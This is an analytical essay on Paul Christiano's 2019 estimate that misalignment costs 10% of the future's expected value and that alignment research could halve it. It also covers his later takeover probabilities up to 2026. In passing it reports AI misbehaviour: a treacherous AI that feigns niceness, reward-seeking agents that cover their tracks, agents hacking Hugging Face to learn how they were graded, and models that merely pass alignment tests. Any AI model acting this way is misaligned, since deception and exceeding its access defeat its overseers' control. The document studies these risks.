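# Paul Christiano's 2019 estimates of how much alignment research reduces AI risk

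## What Christiano estimated in the 2019 interview

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. He roughly estimated the value of this research near the start of an interview on 13 August 2019 with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and that really understanding the problem might reduce that to 5%. One more researcher could contribute about a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. People who compile AI risk estimates have since quoted the 10%, usually without the rest of the calculation.

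### The interview

Asya Bergal, Robert Long and Ronny Fernandez interviewed Christiano, who was then on the safety team at OpenAI. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) also mentions his research post at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, his board seat at the non-profit Ought and his recent degree from the theory group at UC Berkeley.

AI Impacts chose to interview Christiano because he was relatively hopeful. The interview was part of an "AI optimism project" meant to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default (AI Impacts, *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*). The group also interviewed Ernest Davis, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*).

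Christiano was an optimist mainly in comparison with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought alignment extremely hard. In the full transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said his 10% estimate was lower than that of everyone at MIRI but higher than that of almost everyone in the world at large. Despite his relative optimism, he thought the problem deserved a career.

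### What the percentages measure

Christiano first said that alignment alone was "like 10% doominess". When Fernandez asked what that meant, Christiano said that the future is 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be because of our failure to align AI. He confirmed that he meant a change in expected value.

The expected value of the future is what you get by listing the ways the future could go, giving each a value, multiplying each value by its probability and adding up. A loss of 10% in that total can come about in very different ways. Suppose that a future without any alignment failure is worth 100 points:

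| What misaligned AI might do | Expected value | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that it kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 10% |
| 20% chance that people survive but lose half of what the future could have held | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 | 0% |
| Certainty that it makes the future a tenth worse | 1 × 90 = 90 | 0% |

A 10% loss equals a 10% chance of extinction only in the top row. The loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage done if it happens, and in 2019 Christiano estimated the loss without giving separate figures for the chance and the damage.

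Two years later, Christiano said a little more about these estimates in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future "10% or 20% worse", averaged over all outcomes, including those where alignment goes fine. If alignment failed completely, he would expect a loss close to 100%, but not quite that high, because the result is probably not quite as bad as a barren earth. The implied chance of failure should therefore be somewhat higher than the average loss. For example, if each failure destroyed 80% of the future's value, a 10% loss would correspond to a 12.5% chance of failure. If many failures were partial, the chance would have to be higher still.

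Measuring in this way also means Christiano doesn't have to define existential catastrophe. Writers on the subject usually use that term for, roughly, human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, but they disagree about exactly what counts. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential, among other options. Christiano told Filan that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate drops. His percentage therefore includes futures that are much worse without being catastrophic, which an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would leave out.

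Christiano defined misalignment risk as the share of the future's expected value lost because, in his words, "we tried to build an AI that was doing what we want" and the AI was not even trying to do it. He called the corresponding technical problem intent alignment, which means building AI that is trying to do what its operators want. The qualifier "intent" was needed because other people used "alignment" more broadly. He said MIRI used "aligned AI" for an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it, a definition he strongly objected to.

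Many problems with AI fall outside intent alignment. An AI may try to help and still make mistakes. If it botches a nuclear reactor, Christiano would attribute part of the failure to the problem of managing nuclear waste. He also excluded the case where a well-behaved AI later builds a badly behaved successor, reasoning that the first AI will be smarter than we are and better placed to deal with it. MIRI was more inclined to treat that case as part of alignment work. Christiano told Filan about other dangers he does not count as alignment failures, including a war that breaks out during very fast AI-driven change and a slow shift in what people value as machines do more of the thinking.

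### From 10% to one in 20,000

Before giving any figures, Christiano described the general form of the estimate as the fraction of the expected future that we lose by getting alignment wrong, multiplied by how strongly that fraction responds to effort. He called the second factor "elasticity", an economics term that strictly means the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. He then used a simpler method, guessing the current risk and the risk that would remain after a large and successful body of work, and attributing a share of the difference to one person.

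1. The risk falls from 10% to 5%. That is a drop of 5 percentage points, or half of the risk.
2. One additional person contributes a thousandth of the drop: 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 percentage points.
3. As a plain fraction, 0.005% is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

In one line, (0.10 − 0.05) × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000.

The units are easy to get wrong, partly because Christiano spoke of "that 5% change". He meant five percentage points of the future's value. Someone who reads it as a 5% cut in the 10% risk gets a drop of half a point, and then 1 in 200,000 per person, which is ten times too small. The correct figure, 1 in 20,000, is a share of the value of a future without alignment failure, because he defined the 10% against that future. As a share of the future we expect, which is already a tenth less valuable, it would be 1 in 18,000, but the inputs are too rough for that difference to matter.

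The 5% figure assumes that a lot has gone right. In Christiano's description, people have a good theoretical picture of the problem, many of them know what is going on, and there is better information about whether there is a real problem at all. He said that "maybe really nailing all that" could produce the cut. A little later he described the workforce as a thousand people working full time for 20 years, who could halve the risk because almost nobody else was working on it. Dividing that reduction equally gives each person a thousandth of it, the same fraction he assigned to a marginal person, although one more person may add more or less than the average.

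Christiano called one in 20,000 "a good deal". That judgement relies on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should matter greatly in deciding what to do now. He said at the outset that he was reasoning from this view, and Long granted it so that they could discuss the empirical questions. On that view, so much is at stake that a 20,000th of it is a lot for one person to affect. Someone who gives the far future little weight could accept every number and still disagree that it is a good deal.

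### How firmly he held the numbers

Christiano's 10% estimate of the risk was not very firm. As soon as he had explained it, he said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and the firmest bound he offered was that the true figure is less than 50%. That bound allows for a much higher risk. If the risk were 40% and the same work halved it, the drop would be 20 percentage points, and a thousandth of that would be 1 in 5,000.

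He also thought the expected loss was more than 10% if AI arrives soon, so the overall 10% averages a higher figure for early arrival and a lower one for later arrival. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 25% chance that within 20 years AI would be making most human work much faster. If the expected loss in those early cases were 20%, it would have to average about 6.7% in the later ones to keep the overall figure at 10%. The 20% is only illustrative, since Christiano gave no separate figure for early AI.

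Later in the interview, Christiano gave odds of two to one that there is a non-trivial alignment problem at all. He then warned that all the numbers he was going to give were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again. He added that he sometimes anchors on things he has said before. When Bergal offered to feed him some fake past numbers, he played along, saying that if told he had once said 85%, he would reply that it was really probably 82%.

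Christiano's 2021 figure of "10% or 20%" roughly agrees with his 2019 estimate, but because he jokingly admitted to anchoring, it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be. He also said in 2019 that his views varied from day to day more because he was inconsistent than because he had changed his mind, so a move from 10% to about 15% need not reflect new evidence.

### What changed in Shah's summary

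Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom AI Impacts had also interviewed, brought the estimate to a wider audience. At the start of January 2020, less than five months after Christiano's interview, he summarised four of the interviews, including his own, in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, his regular digest of work in the field. He posted the same text as *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers often use this kind of reasoning to choose careers and donations.

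Shah gave most of his space to Christiano's reasons and about two sentences to the estimate. He included the 10% and the 5% but left out the thousandth and the 1 in 20,000, the only figures in the calculation that concern what one person could expect to add. A reader of the newsletter learns that effort could gain five percentage points of the future's value and that the area is therefore very valuable. Anyone who treated those five points as their own expected contribution when choosing a career would overestimate it by a factor of a thousand.

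Shah's newsletter also left out Christiano's qualifications ("made up", under 50%, higher if AI comes soon). Their absence matters more because the order of Shah's summary suggests that Christiano worked through the arguments and arrived at 10%. Shah listed Christiano's "saving throws", the separate ways in which catastrophe could be avoided even if something else has gone wrong, and then wrote that this "leads Paul to estimate" a loss of roughly 10%. In the transcript, Christiano gave the number first, called it random, and offered the saving throws only when Bergal asked why his figure was lower than other people's. He said he had no particularly crisp answer.

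Shah also wrote that "AI risk" reduces the expected value of the future by this amount, whereas Christiano had limited the figure to failures of intent alignment. Taken literally, Shah's sentence means that the 10% covers everything that could go wrong with AI, and that alignment research could halve all of it. If misuse, war and other problems with AI reduced the expected value by another ten percentage points, total AI risk would be 20%, and the same successful research would lower it to 15%, a reduction of a quarter rather than half.

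Shah's use of "AI risk" has some justification. When a commenter on the newsletter objected to it, Shah replied that most people who hear the phrase take it to mean accidents in which an AI pursues goals that are not ours, which is close to what Christiano meant. Others in the thread pointed out that the phrase had an older, wider sense that covered any extinction caused by AI, and at least one participant who had first favored the narrow sense said he was mostly persuaded. Later in his summary, Shah mentioned that Christiano's conception of the problem was narrower than MIRI's, but he did not connect this with the 10%.

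The last change is that Shah credited the fall to 5% to "concerted effort by longtermists". Christiano had talked about understanding, information and a thousand full-time people, and said nothing about their moral views. His version would include an engineer who works on alignment because her employer wants a reliable product. Shah's wording also suggests that 10% is the expected loss if longtermists do nothing more, but Christiano never said how much work he was assuming.

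That baseline fits Shah's own estimate much better. In the same issue he gave around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe "without additional intervention by longtermists". Readers therefore met two 10% figures on one page. Shah's was the probability of a catastrophe without further intervention by longtermists, and Christiano's was a share of expected value with no stated baseline. A commenter on the forum copy of AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* conflated the two, taking Shah to give a 10% credence that AI would not be safe without further intervention and adding that Christiano seemed to share very roughly similar views, "based on Rohin's summaries". The commenter sensibly wanted to stop people from hearing "optimist" as "not worried".

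Some compilers have reported the figure more carefully than others. Aird, who built a public database of existential risk estimates in 2020, listed it as a reduction in expected value under a narrow conception of alignment and quoted the remarks about made-up numbers. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* correctly describes what Christiano was estimating, but lists the 0.1 in a column headed "Probability", a few rows below Toby Ord's 0.1 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120.

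## Why he put the loss from misalignment at 10 percent

In the interview with AI Impacts, Christiano defended his 10% estimate mainly against people who thought it was too low. His first reason was that very few problems can be bad enough to destroy a tenth of the future's value, so he started out doubting that any particular one was. His second was that several separate things would have to go wrong before misaligned AI did that much damage. These reasons explain why his estimate was so far below MIRI's, though they don't lead to 10% specifically.

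### Few problems can be that bad

Christiano used the first reason as a prior, or what one should expect before hearing the specific arguments. If each problem destroys a tenth of the value that remains, seven problems leave less than half of the future's value, 22 leave less than a tenth, and a hundred leave 0.9^100, or about 1 part in 38,000. So if the future is still worth a good deal, only a handful of problems can be this large.

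For AI specifically, he also started from the view that people who build an AI will probably build it to try to do what they want, so he put the burden on pessimists to explain why the builders would fail.

How much the prior should change anyone's estimate depends on whether AI is a typical problem. If only 20 of 1,000 candidate problems could be this large, one picked at random would have a 2% chance of being among them. But AI wasn't picked at random. People worry about it because it might take over most human work and many human decisions, which already sets it apart from nearly all the other candidates.

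Rohin Shah put the prior at the top of his newsletter summary, and several readers objected to it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, checked the transcript and still saw no reason to accept the argument. It starts from the assumption that the future has a lot of expected value, and Turner asked why we should assume that. He thought there were good arguments for the assumption, but Christiano hadn't given any.

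Christiano appears to have answered this himself, since Richard Ngo, another researcher in the thread, calls the answer "Paul's argument". In it, a person doesn't know whether their world is "fragile", with a hundred things that each cut its value by 10%, or "robust", with none. The robust world is worth about 38,000 times as much (rounded down to 10,000 in the comment). Even if the person is 99% sure that their world is fragile, the remaining 1% holds 99.7% of the expected value, so they should mostly plan for the robust case. Christiano applied the same reasoning to different routes to a good future within one world, and to moral views that disagree about whether this world is a lost cause.

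Rafael Harth replied that this explains where the value is, not what is probable. Another commenter gave the example of someone falling from a 90-storey building. Most of that person's expected utility comes from the cases where there is a net, but that doesn't make a net likely. This commenter thought the decision theory looked right but found it "a lot less comforting than the interview made it sound". Ngo agreed with Christiano's argument but wanted the summaries to state it properly, and Rohin Shah later added a link to the comment beside the disputed sentence.

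Harth is right about probability, but Christiano's 10% is a share of expected value, so it already weights each possible world by how much there is to lose in it. If the split is again 99 to 1, and AI is one of the hundred hazards in the fragile worlds and harmless in the robust ones, then misaligned AI is 99% likely to do its 10% damage. Yet the loss on Christiano's measure is only about 0.03%, because the damage falls on worlds that have almost no value left. The prior is therefore a fair reason for a low figure on his measure, but not for thinking that AI is unlikely to go wrong, which is what most people would take a low figure to mean.

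A commenter called Ofer pointed out that a gap remains even on Christiano's measure, because some worlds may contain a single very risky thing that destroys 10% or 90% of the value, depending on whether people take it seriously. Those worlds still have plenty of value at stake, and perhaps they should count most in our decisions. The prior limits the number of huge hazards but not the size of the biggest one, and AI is the obvious candidate for the biggest.

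On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rohin Shah had posted the same summary, one reader imagined several "death stars" that each destroy 90% of the Earth's value. The first takes it from 100 to 10, the second from 10 to 1, and the third from 1 to 0.1. Three hazards can each destroy 90% because some value always remains. Another commenter compared this to the O-ring theory in economics, in which a product is good only if workers do every task well. Removing one death star gains 0.9 points if the other two remain and 90 points if they are already gone. Work on AI could therefore look almost worthless by itself and still be essential, provided that other people deal with pandemics and nuclear war. A 10% loss is 10% of whatever the future would otherwise be worth, which may not be much.

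### The saving throws

Christiano said that his saving throws were a major reason for his relatively low number. (In role-playing games, a saving throw is a roll of the dice that lets a character escape harm.) He listed five:

- There may be no real problem.
- If there is one, developers may cope with it just by trying.
- If trying isn't enough, researchers may work out a full solution on paper in advance.
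- If nobody finds a solution, people may choose not to build AIs that destroy everything they value.
- Even if they build unaligned AI, the result may not be that bad.

He gave rough odds for two of these: two to one that there is a non-trivial problem, and "at least a third chance" that researchers would solve it on paper, with no extra engineering needed. The table's figures for the other three, 60% each, are invented. The table is an illustration, not a reconstruction of how he reached 10%.

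| What has to go wrong | Illustrative figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| There is a real problem | 2/3 (Christiano's odds) | 67% |
| Nobody solves it on paper | 2/3 (Christiano's odds) | 44% |
| Developers fail to cope by trying | 60% (invented) | 27% |
| People build the AI anyway | 60% (invented) | 16% |
| Share of the future's value lost if they do | 60% (invented) | 9.6% |

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. The loss would be 23% if each were 80%, and about 3% if each were 40%. The last row is particularly doubtful. Christiano said that this saving throw "doesn't do much of the work", which fits his later remark to Filan that a complete failure would mean losing almost everything. If the share lost were 95%, the total would rise from 9.6% to 15%.

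He also knew that simply multiplying the probabilities is wrong here, because the failures are correlated. An incompetent society is more likely to fail at the research and more likely to build the dangerous system anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is competent. A competent society fails to find the solution on paper a third of the time, fails at coping 30% of the time, and fails at restraint 30% of the time. An incompetent one never finds the solution on paper and fails at each of the other two 90% of the time. The average failure rates are the same as in the table, but the expected loss is 17%. If the three failures overlapped as much as their rates allow, it would be 24%.

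Partial successes, on the other hand, would make the loss smaller. Christiano thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. For example, the problem might turn out milder than it could have been, while researchers have some theoretical understanding, developers improvise reasonably well, and people are somewhat careful. Together these might be enough, even if none would be alone. Shah's summary left this out and said that any one saving throw "suffices to avoid doom", so a reader would assume that catastrophe follows whenever none fully succeeds. Christiano did think that several of them could each be enough alone, but he expected that good outcomes would usually need a bit of each. He didn't say how large either effect was, so it's unclear whether the true loss is above or below the simple product.

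Christiano put the odds that there is a problem at all at only two to one. He wasn't persuaded by the common argument that an AI will almost certainly end up with a wrong goal because the right one is a tiny target in a huge space of possible goals. He replied that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny part of the space of all programs, and people still manage to write them. He took two narrower arguments more seriously. Overseers may be unable to distinguish an AI that is doing the right thing from one that is only pretending, and for some tasks they may have no test of what the right thing is. Either would be enough to cause trouble, which is a reason for pessimism, but he didn't think these arguments justified 90% confidence that there is a problem.

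### MIRI's case for a much higher figure

MIRI's researchers could have reached a very different answer with the same table, since 95% in every row gives a loss of 77%. According to Christiano, they thought aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built by extending existing techniques, was probably impossible, and they put the chance of a solution on paper close to zero. He was describing views he disagreed with, and he admitted that he and MIRI had made little headway in debating them.

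MIRI argued, in part, that even if aligning an AI is only a little harder than building one, it adds steps that a large, chaotic organisation can get wrong, and that many organisations will be trying at once. This is a serious objection to Christiano because two of his saving throws (coping by trial and error, and choosing not to build) depend on such organisations behaving sensibly.

Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about whether people would listen. MIRI thought it already had strong evidence that the problem was hard, but most machine learning researchers were unmoved, so it had little reason to expect better evidence to persuade them. Christiano wasn't convinced himself, so it didn't surprise him that others weren't. If the problem did turn out to be hard, he expected clearer evidence to appear, and people would have reason to heed it because nobody wants to build an AI that will destroy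 what they value. He said he would be about as pessimistic as MIRI, or perhaps slightly less, if he learned both that prosaic alignment was insolubly hard and that nobody would ever be able to explain this better than MIRI could in 2019.

MIRI often compared AI training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures with many other goals. Christiano preferred to imagine a breeder who wants an animal slightly smarter than a human, but docile and friendly, and he thought that might well work. MIRI's researchers doubted that such an animal would stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation. Christiano answered that it would only need to help breed the next, slightly smarter one. If each handover to a successor had a 98% chance of going well, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one failure in 20 handovers. But Christiano's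 10% leaves out failures by an AI's own successors, so it wouldn't include most of that risk even if he agreed with MIRI about it.

### What he expected to learn from

Christiano told AI Impacts that he could learn from how institutions handle similar problems and from further work on paper, but his most concrete examples came from AI systems. He wanted to see how oddly models behave in situations they weren't trained on, and whether simple oversight still works once models have knowledge that their overseers lack. His main example was an AI that behaves nicely so that people will trust it and it can "stab you in the back later". If he saw this for the first time, he would learn that it really does happen despite modest efforts to prevent it.

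By September 2026 he thought some evidence of this kind had arrived. In a personal statement that month, he wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thought public evidence from recent incidents suggested it was more than that. An incident in which an agent covers its tracks would match his 2019 example only in part, because the agent is deceiving its overseers but isn't necessarily behaving well now in order to betray them later.

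### His later figures

In 2023 Christiano published a list of his probabilities for bad outcomes from AI, partly because people had misunderstood numbers he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. By takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them. The 22% consists of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for even smarter AI that those systems build later. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. This includes the 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia.

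| Year | Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | Share of expected value lost to misalignment | No limit |
| 2021 | 10–20% | Roughly the same | No limit |
| 2023 | 15% | Chance that AI built by humans takes over | Until human mental work is basically obsolete |
| 2023 | 22% | The same, plus takeover by AI that AI builds | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI |
| 2023 | 46% | Chance of an irreversibly damaged future, from takeover or other causes | Within ten years of powerful AI |
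| 2026 | 4% and 15% | Chance of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | The next year and the next three years |

The gap between the 10% and the 46% mostly reflects different questions rather than an almost fivefold increase in Christiano's worry over four years. The closest match to the 2019 figure is the 15%, which also leaves out successors, war and dystopia. But the 15% is the probability of a takeover, while the 10% is an expected loss of the future's value. Christiano wrote that a takeover might not kill people or even be objectively terrible, though he thought it would be pretty bad in expectation. If a takeover destroyed two thirds of the future's value on average, a 15% chance of one would mean an expected loss of exactly 10%.

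The 2023 figures already account for realistic efforts to prevent takeover. He guessed that with no such effort, the 15% would be more like 50%. He was as casual about precision as in 2019. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He said the 15% was the only number really related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one.

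His most recent figures date from September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and had since worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In a statement that month explaining why he was joining, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that it averages about 6% a year in the second and third years.

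Christiano gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then speed up the next, perhaps fast enough to produce superintelligence. The second was the danger from reward-seeking agents. He thought such rapid acceleration would make these agents harder to align and would quickly make failures more harmful.

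The 15% in the 2026 statement is more alarming than the 15% from 2023 because it covers only three years. Some of the increase follows from his 2019 view that the expected loss was above 10% if AI came soon. It now looks as though it will, so his estimate should have gone up even if he had learned nothing new about alignment. Christiano hasn't said how much of the future's value he thinks would survive a loss of control. If 90% of it were lost, the risk over the next three years alone would reduce the future's expected value by 13.5%, which is more than his 2019 estimate for all time. If half were lost, the reduction would be 7.5%.

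## Whether more alignment work could halve the risk

Christiano described what might cut the risk from 10% to 5% in two ways. One was a state of knowledge in which people understand the problem and know whether it is real. The other was an amount of labour, a thousand people working for 20 years. That much labour might not produce the knowledge, because the thousand people could spend those years on a theory that doesn't fit the AI that companies end up building. It might also be more than is needed, since a few dozen people could find the right idea in five years.

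Learning whether there is a real problem doesn't by itself lower the risk. At Christiano's odds of two to one that there is, an overall expected loss of 10% means a loss of 15% if the problem is real and nothing if it isn't. Research that settled the question would move the estimate to 15% or to zero, but the expected loss before the answer was known would still be 10%. To lower it to 5%, people who learned that the problem was real would have to respond well enough to halve the 15% loss.

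### What the 10% already assumes

Christiano never said how much alignment work he assumed in his 10% estimate. He must have assumed some, because one of his reasons for a low figure was the chance, at least one in three, that researchers would solve the problem on paper. He probably didn't assume the full thousand-person programme, since he thought such a programme could achieve so much because almost nobody cared about the problem.

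The table shows why this matters. Only the 10% and 5% figures are Christiano's.

| What the 10% stands for | Risk with no alignment work | Risk with the work expected anyway | Risk after a large extra effort | Credit to all alignment work | Credit to the extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no work | 10% | 7% | 5% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Risk with the work expected anyway | 20% | 10% | 5% | 15 points | 5 points |

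The last column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to join the field. Christiano's later figures fit the bottom row better. In 2023, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15% with realistic efforts to prevent it and about 50% without them. The difference of about 35 percentage points is his estimate of the effect of work he already expected, though "efforts" presumably include caution by developers as well as research.

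Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists means they could reduce the risk by at most ten percentage points. But he expected other machine learning researchers to do a great deal to reduce it, because they would see problems coming and nobody wants to build unaligned AI. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody did anything, those researchers cut it to 10%, and longtermists then cut it to 5%. Alignment work as a whole would have reduced the risk by 25 points, with longtermists responsible for five of them. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* uses a different baseline, in which the field hardly grows, and argues that even then there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

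### How research could lower the risk

Three of Christiano's saving throws depend on work that people could do now: solving the problem on paper, coping with it by trial and error, and choosing not to build dangerous systems. To halve the risk through paper solutions alone, researchers would have to raise their chance of success from one third to two thirds. If the improvement were spread evenly over all three, each kind of failure would need to become only about a fifth less likely, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. (Both sums treat the failures as independent, which Christiano didn't believe.)

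Christiano wanted a solution on paper to need no extra engineering and to keep aligned AI competitive, meaning about as capable as unaligned AI. A safe method that makes AI much less useful might lower the risk very little, because developers would have a strong reason to skip it. He thought MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one narrow job.

Research can also make trial and error work better. One of Christiano's examples was adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. This can fail if the model misbehaves only in response to a signal that is easy to recognise but hard to construct, because developers who can't produce the signal never see the failure. Christiano suggested two fixes. Developers might only have to show that a failure is conceivable, without producing an input that triggers it, or researchers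 might look inside the model to see what its behaviour depends on. He thought it plausible that one of these would work. MIRI's researchers were sure that neither would, because they thought both missed the real difficulty.

Persuading developers could help even if alignment turned out to be impossible. Christiano thought there was a big difference between telling them that improvising might fail and showing them that it can't work, though he didn't expect the argument ever to become quite that conclusive.

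Some people have since been persuaded, mostly by accidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the best-known case. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. After a run of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Slowing down is much less than declining to build. People also still disagree about what the incidents mean, and Kapoor and Narayanan place their own view between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

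### Clean problems and messy ones

Christiano was hopeful about a solution on paper partly because of his experience with algorithms. He said that if you make up algorithm problems at random, many will be impossible, many of the rest will take a year to solve, and many of those left over will take ten years or a hundred. But few clean problems still look very hard after society has worked on them for a decade, in his view. He therefore saw early failures as weak evidence against a solution, because he had often seen the first few attempts at a problem fail and the problem get solved after ten years of effort.

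In Shah's summary of the claim, clean problems are usually either solvable within 10 years or provably impossible. AI Impacts put the limit at 100 years in its summary. Which figure is right matters greatly for a 20-year programme.

Proving that something is impossible can take a long time too. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is precisely defined, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved that in the more than 50 years since Stephen Cook framed it. P versus NP is famous because it is hard, so it can't refute a claim about typical problems. Still, if alignment were impossible and that were similarly hard to prove, developers might build dangerous systems long before anyone could show them a proof.

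Shah accepted the claim about clean problems but didn't think alignment was one. Nobody can state it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "optimization" or "trying to do something", so he expected it to be messier and perhaps to take longer. Christiano had partly allowed for this, since he thought messy problems were less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of work. Even if no method could align AI at every level of sophistication, one that worked nearly all the time might be good enough. If Shah is right, a complete theory is less likely, but the amount of work may matter more, because researchers can remove parts of the risk one at a time.

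The economist Robin Hanson expected most early work to be ineffective, because the problem was not yet clear and there was no concrete design to work on. He thought effort would become much more useful once either changed, so he preferred to save the resources for later. He suggested that perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem, which over 20 years would be a tenth of the labour in Christiano's programme. Shah noted that this was more or less an argument against his own job, but he agreed with almost all of it.

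Hanson was partly right about the early work. In the 2026 LessWrong post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an author who calls himself Roger reviews worries common before ChatGPT and finds that several don't apply to language models. For example, researchers worried that nobody could write a formula for human values detailed enough to train an AI on, but language models gain a good understanding of those values from text. Roger adds that the danger to human survival comes from an AI that understands what people want and doesn't care.

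Other early work has remained useful. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. Christiano had also argued that different kinds of AI share many alignment problems, so work on one kind can carry over to another. Hanson's reason for waiting no longer applies, because he expected advanced AI to take centuries and researchers now have very concrete designs to study.

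### Comparing alignment with other large projects

Roger also tried to measure how much work alignment needs. He started with a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. He then asked AI models for rough estimates of the labour in each project.

| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
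| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 2001–2026 |
| Christiano's programme | 20,000 | 20 years |

Roger concluded that alignment will probably take more work than steam engine safety and less than the Apollo programme, unless it needs a conceptual breakthrough. P versus NP is an example of a problem that needs one. It has received less work than steam engine safety and remains unsolved, because few people can work on it and nobody knows which idea is missing.

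The alignment row is very uncertain. One AI model's estimate of the total was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and another's was 12,000 to 26,000. The field may have done less than a fifth of Christiano's 20,000 person-years or more than all of them, and some of that work came before 2019.

Roger roughly estimates that 10% to 20% of the work is done. His middle figure for the work so far is about 10,000 person-years, so the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 if progress is proportional to labour, which it may not be. But his estimate is for removing most of the risk from early superintelligence, while Christiano wanted only to halve a narrower risk. By comparison, 20,000 person-years looks a little low, but not absurd.

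Far more people now take the alignment problem seriously, but their work hasn't yet produced a good theory of it or the knowledge Christiano described. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, to put it generously. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment tests.

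Roger's estimate of the chance of doom has at least halved. He attributes some of the drop to research, but much of it to luck and to the kind of AI that companies happened to build. So if the risk does fall by half, research may be only part of the reason.

### How much time there will be

More recent estimates of how much safety work can reduce the risk depend heavily on the time available. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. His intermediate cases include one in which the US government secures one to three years for the work and another in which the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months.

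Halving the risk looks modest next to a tenfold difference, though the whole gap can't be credited to research, since a world that agrees to spend ten years on safety is also more careful in other ways. The shorter cases are a problem for Christiano's programme too, because a thousand people working for nine months supply only 750 person-years. Supplying 20,000 person-years in that time would take nearly 27,000 people.

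Christiano no longer expects to have until 2039, twenty years after the interview. He told Patel in November 2026 that, on the current trajectory, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is consistent with his 2019 guess of at least a one in three chance of a solution on paper, and several approaches together could do better than any one of them. But he now hopes that AI systems will find the solution during a period of very rapid progress.

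If AI systems do much of the alignment work, human person-years will no longer be a good measure of research effort. Roger suggests that fairly trustworthy AI systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, leaving people to plan, supervise and check it. Checking could then be the main limit on progress, especially if tests can't distinguish an aligned AI from one that has learned to pass them.

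### Whether today's low risk is due to alignment

The safety of current AI systems may be weak evidence that alignment work is succeeding. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was unlikely as of July 2026. Its argument starts from the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they couldn't do much harm in secret even if they were misaligned.

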